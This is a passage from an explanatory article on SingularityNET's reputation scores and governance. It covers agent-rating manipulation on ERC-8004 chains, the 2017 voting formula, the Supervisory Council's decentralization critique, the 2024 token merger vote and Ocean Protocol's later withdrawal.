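Weighted liquid rank became open-source software. Aigents, a platform from Kolonin's group, offered part of the 2018 design to the public, and the 2019 papers describe a prototype for SingularityNET. *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (2022) reports tests of several generations of the method on real and simulated data, and *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* (2026) extends it to several sources of reputation.

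By around 2024, however, the scores in use at SingularityNET mostly measured how much time people spent in the community. Deep Funding, the grant program, had hired the software company Photrek to calculate a score from people's activity on its voting site, which then adjusted the weight of their votes on grants. Photrek also studied whether its tool could score the computers that run other networks, according to its *SingularityNET Community Contribution Scores Final Report* (2023). In the Ambassador Program, which token holders started in 2022 to build the community, members earned the right to make proposals and vote by completing 12 hours of participation and 6 hours of tasks.

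The Supervisory Council objected that such scores favored people with free time over busy experts and ignored the quality of their work. A single score also covered every skill, so it could not distinguish an excellent marketer from an excellent developer, although the 2018 design had kept different fields separate. The council also warned that people with high scores could use their extra voting weight to support their own proposals and so gain more weight in the next round. The benefit deciders in the 2017 plan would have faced the same temptation.

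### Agent ratings in 2026

Newer agent networks have the same problem on a larger scale. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains that use the ERC-8004 standard, from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May. Almost none of the feedback came with proof of payment or a link to a task.

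| Blockchain | Feedback with no payment proof or task link | Reviewers suspected of coordination | Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 98.7% | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 100.0% | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 99.3% | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

The researchers suspected reviewers of coordinating when their accounts had received their first money from the same source, which is good evidence but not proof. The low cost of manipulation is more certain, because anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it, and an owner can get around that rule by opening another account. For the median agent, a single perfect rating was enough to raise its score above 90. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times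 the cost of the attack.

ERC-8004 also lets reviewers choose their own scale. Under the label "review", some people scored out of 5 and others out of 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The standard includes a warning against averaging all the feedback and relies on other developers to build filters, but Xiong and colleagues found that the system it describes for rating reviewers didn't yet exist.

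Weighted liquid rank would have excluded nearly all of this feedback because it gives no weight to ratings without payments. SingularityNET's researchers were right to tie ratings to payments, but cheaters can still get around this by paying themselves.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle (2026), in *Anduin*, addressed reputation manipulation by giving each buyer a personal ranking of sellers. A seller gets credit only from customers who have also paid a seller the buyer already uses, so a cheater has to spend real money at businesses it doesn't own. The team built the rankings from 66 million x402 payments and simulated attacks on 813 buyers. Manipulating the rankings cost the equivalent of 20% of what those buyers had spent in total. But a buyer with no past payments gets no ranking.

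*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the possible loss instead. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust with enough unused capacity connect the buyer to the seller. If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to cheaters, they have at most $20 at risk, whether the cheaters control five accounts or 10,000. Someone still has to choose the first trusted agents. The check also costs about 4 to 21 cents for a common payment, while the median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent.

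## Who was to govern the network, and who did

SingularityNET's founders also wanted reputation to help decide who ran the network. According to Built on Cardano, the whitepaper described the network as a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative", similar to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). A DAO's members vote on its rules and spending, and smart contracts carry out many of the decisions.

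In singnet's summary of the 2017 plan, the Foundation's board would at first lead the network's design and daily operation. An outside auditor would monitor whether the Foundation acted ethically and in the public interest. The community would take over once enough people and companies were using the network. According to an early Invest in Blockchain article, the Foundation would be a nonprofit and would eventually become a fully democratic, self-sustaining organization.

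Neither summary gives a number of users that would trigger the handover, which suggests that the Foundation would decide when the community was ready to replace it. According to Built on Cardano, the Foundation also had to approve every change that voters passed. A veto is a sensible precaution in a young network, because someone could buy many cheap tokens and vote to empty the reward pool. But it also meant the community could take power only with the Foundation's consent.

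### The 2017 voting rule

The whitepaper's formula gave each owner votes from two sources. In words, it was:

votes = a term based on the logarithm of the owner's tokens + a term based on the ranks of the owner's agents

The first term gives more votes to people with more money in the network, but the logarithm makes each extra token count for less. With a base-10 logarithm, an owner needs ten times as many tokens to gain one more vote. The second term gives votes to owners whose agents have a high reputation or benefit rank. The table compares two voters, assuming a well-rated agent is worth three votes. The numbers are invented for illustration.

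| Voter | Tokens | One token, one vote | 2017 rule: votes from tokens | 2017 rule: votes from agents | 2017 rule: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Owner of a well-rated translation agent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Under one token, one vote, it would take more than 10,000 such owners to outvote the investor. Under the 2017 rule, two are enough.

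The translation agent's owner could try to claim 30 votes instead of 3 by splitting the agent into ten, one for each language. According to singnet, the formula included a correction to prevent this. One possible correction is to make the ten agents share the original three votes. Osiris' *Reputation and Stake-based Voting*, a similar set of rules for a different token, removes any gain from splitting an agent that holds fewer than about 100,000 tokens.

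The investor could do better by opening 10,000 accounts with 1,000 tokens in each. This would raise the investor's votes from 7 to 30,000 under the logarithmic rule, but would make no difference under one token, one vote. The logarithmic rule therefore works only if there is a way to tell which accounts belong to the same person. Osiris requires owners to pass identity checks before they vote, but such checks are awkward in a network where strangers can trade under invented names.

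### The 2019 timetable and the move to AGIX

*Whitepaper 2.0* set out a schedule based on one token, one vote. SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, the Supervisory Council's 2024 study of how the Foundation could hand over power, gives the stages:

| Year | What token holders would vote on | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Minor changes | 51% |
| 3 and 4 | Major changes | 51% |
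| 5 | Major changes | 65% |

Giving each token one vote requires no identity checks, but it favors the largest holders. The founders and the Foundation were allotted 260 million of the original billion tokens. If they kept all of these and voted with them, and the owners of another 200 million tokens also voted, the founders and the Foundation would have 57% of the votes, enough to pass a major change alone in year 3 but not in year 5.

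If the years are counted from February 2019, the move from AGI to AGIX in 2021 fell in year 3, when token holders were due to start voting on major changes. Holders approved the Foundation's plan for the new tokens in a vote, but it was nonbinding.

The plan gave half of the newly created tokens to the Foundation and 30% to Deep Funding, the grant program. The Supervisory Council got 1.5%, a third of which went to the Ambassador Program. Almost a third of the new tokens were thus allocated to programs run with the community, but the Foundation's staff controlled the wallets and approved individual expenses. These included the expenses of the Council, which studied how the Foundation could give up power.

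The Foundation adopted the 65% majority for large strategic decisions, but only the Foundation could call a vote. It also chose which wallets could take part, the date on which it counted their tokens, and the voting method. Token holders could reject the Foundation's proposals but could not amend them or put their own to a vote.

### The Supervisory Council

In spring 2023, SingularityNET (2023) announced that it was moving toward a "Community DAO" and asked its followers what they wanted from a new Supervisory Council. It had elected councils before, with different responsibilities. Fewer than 100 people voted for the council that wrote the *Blueprint*, although more than 4,000 had bought tokens in the 2017 public sale. The new members wrote that at their first meeting they "had no idea why the voters had voted for us".

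They served for seven months, until May 2024, and their main task was to write the *Blueprint*. Its four main authors were Grace Rachmany and Daniel Ospina of the Council, Elizabeth Cusma of the task force that the Council appointed to help, and Esther Galfalvi of the Foundation. Their recommendations were not binding. Before they finished, the Foundation put its largest decision since the token sale to a vote, and the Council publicly opposed it.

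### The merger vote of 2024

In March 2024, SingularityNET announced that it would merge its token with those of Fetch.ai, which builds software for AI agents, and Ocean Protocol, which provides a market for data. Goertzel's main argument was that no single party should own or control advanced AI. He wanted companies to release it "in an open, democratic and decentralized way", according to the press release, wallstreet-online's *Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*. The three projects expected to achieve more together than alone.

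The Foundation negotiated the terms in private, announced them and then called the vote. There is a good reason to keep such talks secret, because the conversion rates determined each token's value in the merger and anyone who learned them early could have made money by trading. The Council itself accepted that consulting the community during merger talks might be impractical.

The secrecy after the announcement is harder to defend. The three projects also drafted the combined organization's constitution in private and planned to publish it only after the vote. A yes vote would also approve the constitution, so token holders who voted yes would be approving rules they had not seen.

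Holders of Fetch.ai's token, FET, voted on the merger with AGIX from 8 to 13 April. Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) records 99.55% in favor on a turnout of 43.79%, with at least 40% required for the vote to count. The near-unanimous result is less impressive under this rule, because opponents could reasonably have stayed away, hoping turnout would fall short.

AGIX holders approved the merger the same month, and Fetch.ai announced the result on 16 April in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024). BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes token holders' support as overwhelming. But voting power depended on the number of tokens held, so a few large holders could have supplied most of that support.

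While the AGIX vote was open, some of SingularityNET's most active members met to discuss it. Deep Funding's *Miro Board comments from DF Focus Group Listening Session 11th April 2024* (2024) groups their comments as positive, ambivalent or negative, with none under positive. One person called the vote "decentralisation theatre". Another felt that even voting no would legitimize the process. Several found it rushed, and one was unsure how the Foundation calculated voting power. One wanted an option to abstain, which FET holders had.

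Others were more sympathetic. One participant favored the merger but not the way the Foundation had handled it. Another saw it as a chance to stop multinational companies from dominating AI, and a third said that people shouldn't expect a corporate structure to keep them informed. The participants chose to attend, so their views don't show what most token holders thought. One participant pointed out that nobody at the session was "Agix-rich". Under the 2017 rule, someone with 1,000 tokens would have had nearly half as many token-based votes as someone with 10 million.

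The Council objected mainly to the concentration of power, which it considered a threat to safe and ethical AI. Some community members also worried that the new token holders would have different aims. If all two billion AGIX were converted, they would become about 867 million tokens, a third of the planned total of 2.63 billion. AGIX holders, who had held all the votes on SingularityNET's major decisions, would then have at most a third of the votes in the alliance. Even if they all voted together, they could not block a proposal that needed 65%.

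The Foundation and the Council issued a joint statement about the alliance during the vote. According to a participant in the Deep Funding session, they agreed to hold further discussions with the community about decentralization. The participant asked when these would happen and why the community had to wait for the Foundation to set a date. Someone else complained that the Council had no mandate to issue the statement. In the week the result came out, members at the SingularityNET Ambassador Program's town hall were still discussing who had initiated the merger, according to the program's meeting notes, *Week 16* (2024).

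### What the Council found

The Council found only "pockets of decentralization". The Ambassador Program, for example, set its own membership rules and made its own decisions by consensus, but it had no say in decisions about SingularityNET as a whole and did not control its own wallet. The Foundation set the strategy, which mostly followed Goertzel's ideas about general intelligence. During the merger vote, the Council noticed that the Foundation's employees never publicly disagreed with its position. That is normal in a company, but the Council questioned whether it should be in an organization that wanted to decentralize.

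The Council's most serious criticism concerned safety. It wrote that SingularityNET was spending more and more on development and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety". It gave no figures, so the size of the gap is hard to judge, but it described specific failings. Nobody oversaw the ethics or safety of the Foundation's work on general intelligence, or of the projects that Deep Funding paid for. The Foundation had started a global initiative on AI ethics, but it was underfunded and appeared to have no binding power. A framework for managing risks was at an early stage. The 2017 plan gave part of this work to an outside auditor, but in 2024 the Foundation had no obligation to submit to an outside audit.

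The Council had just lost a public dispute with the Foundation, which may have sharpened the *Blueprint*'s language. Still, one of its main authors worked for the Foundation, as did two other contributors. Its central findings are also about formal powers, such as who can call a vote or sign for a payment, which are easier to establish than motives.

To give the community real influence, the Council recommended citizens' assemblies, in which people from different groups study a question together before deciding on it. It also wanted token holders to vote on proposals from outside the Foundation and an independent body to enforce ethical rules. It suggested judging whether such a body had any power by checking whether it had ever stopped one of the Foundation's projects.

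Another suggestion was to base votes on more than tokens, for instance by giving more weight to people who knew the community's current situation well. This resembles the 2017 idea that voting power should depend partly on contribution. *Reputation & Voting Weight System* later set out Deep Funding's requirements for such a system, which would count contributions other than money and verify identities while protecting privacy. But that system was for votes on grants, and SingularityNET had counted only tokens in decisions as large as the merger.

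### The alliance after the merger

The *Blueprint* describes a governing council with two representatives from each of the three organizations. The council would decide when to release tokens. Large changes, such as admitting a new member, would need approval from both the token holders and the council. The Superintelligence Alliance's *Leadership and Governance* names Goertzel as chief executive and Humayun Sheikh, Fetch.ai's founder, as chairman, with Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy representing Ocean Protocol. The three organizations remained separate and shared a token. CUDOS, which supplies computing power, joined later.

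The alliance's members shared a token but remained separate organizations, which caused trouble when Ocean Protocol wanted to leave. On 9 October 2025, Ocean withdrew its directors and resigned with immediate effect. It wanted independent control of its token's economics, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, and said that exchanges could list its old token again. Token holders had voted to create the alliance, but Ocean only had to give notice to leave it.

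The remaining directors responded in a statement from the Superintelligence Alliance. They accused Ocean of an apparent breach of its contracts with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET and said its actions had lowered the price of the shared token. They suspended the service that converted old tokens into FET while they sought legal advice. About 110 million FET, roughly 4% of the planned total, had not yet been converted. The directors asked their lawyers whether the community could decide what to do with these tokens, including whether to destroy them.

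The directors suspended conversions on their own authority and considered a community vote only for the leftover tokens. Acting quickly may have been prudent, but anyone who still held unconverted tokens had to wait for the board. Ocean's departure left Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS in the alliance. Seven months later, in May 2026, the alliance's leadership page still listed Pon and McConaghy as Ocean's representatives.

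Goertzel now expects ASI:Chain, the alliance's planned blockchain, to support democratic governance. He described two safeguards to DL News. Developers would be able to verify what a program will do before it runs, and the chain's voting rules and built-in delays would help prevent malicious changes.

The Council had already rejected part of this argument in 2024, when it wrote that neither open-source code nor a decentralized blockchain could replace including the people whom general intelligence will affect, by which it meant all of humanity. Verification can show that a program follows its specification, but people still have to decide what the specification should be. Goertzel named delegated proof of stake, a system in which token holders elect the operators who run the chain. Votes normally count in proportion to the tokens each voter holds, so people without tokens would have no vote.
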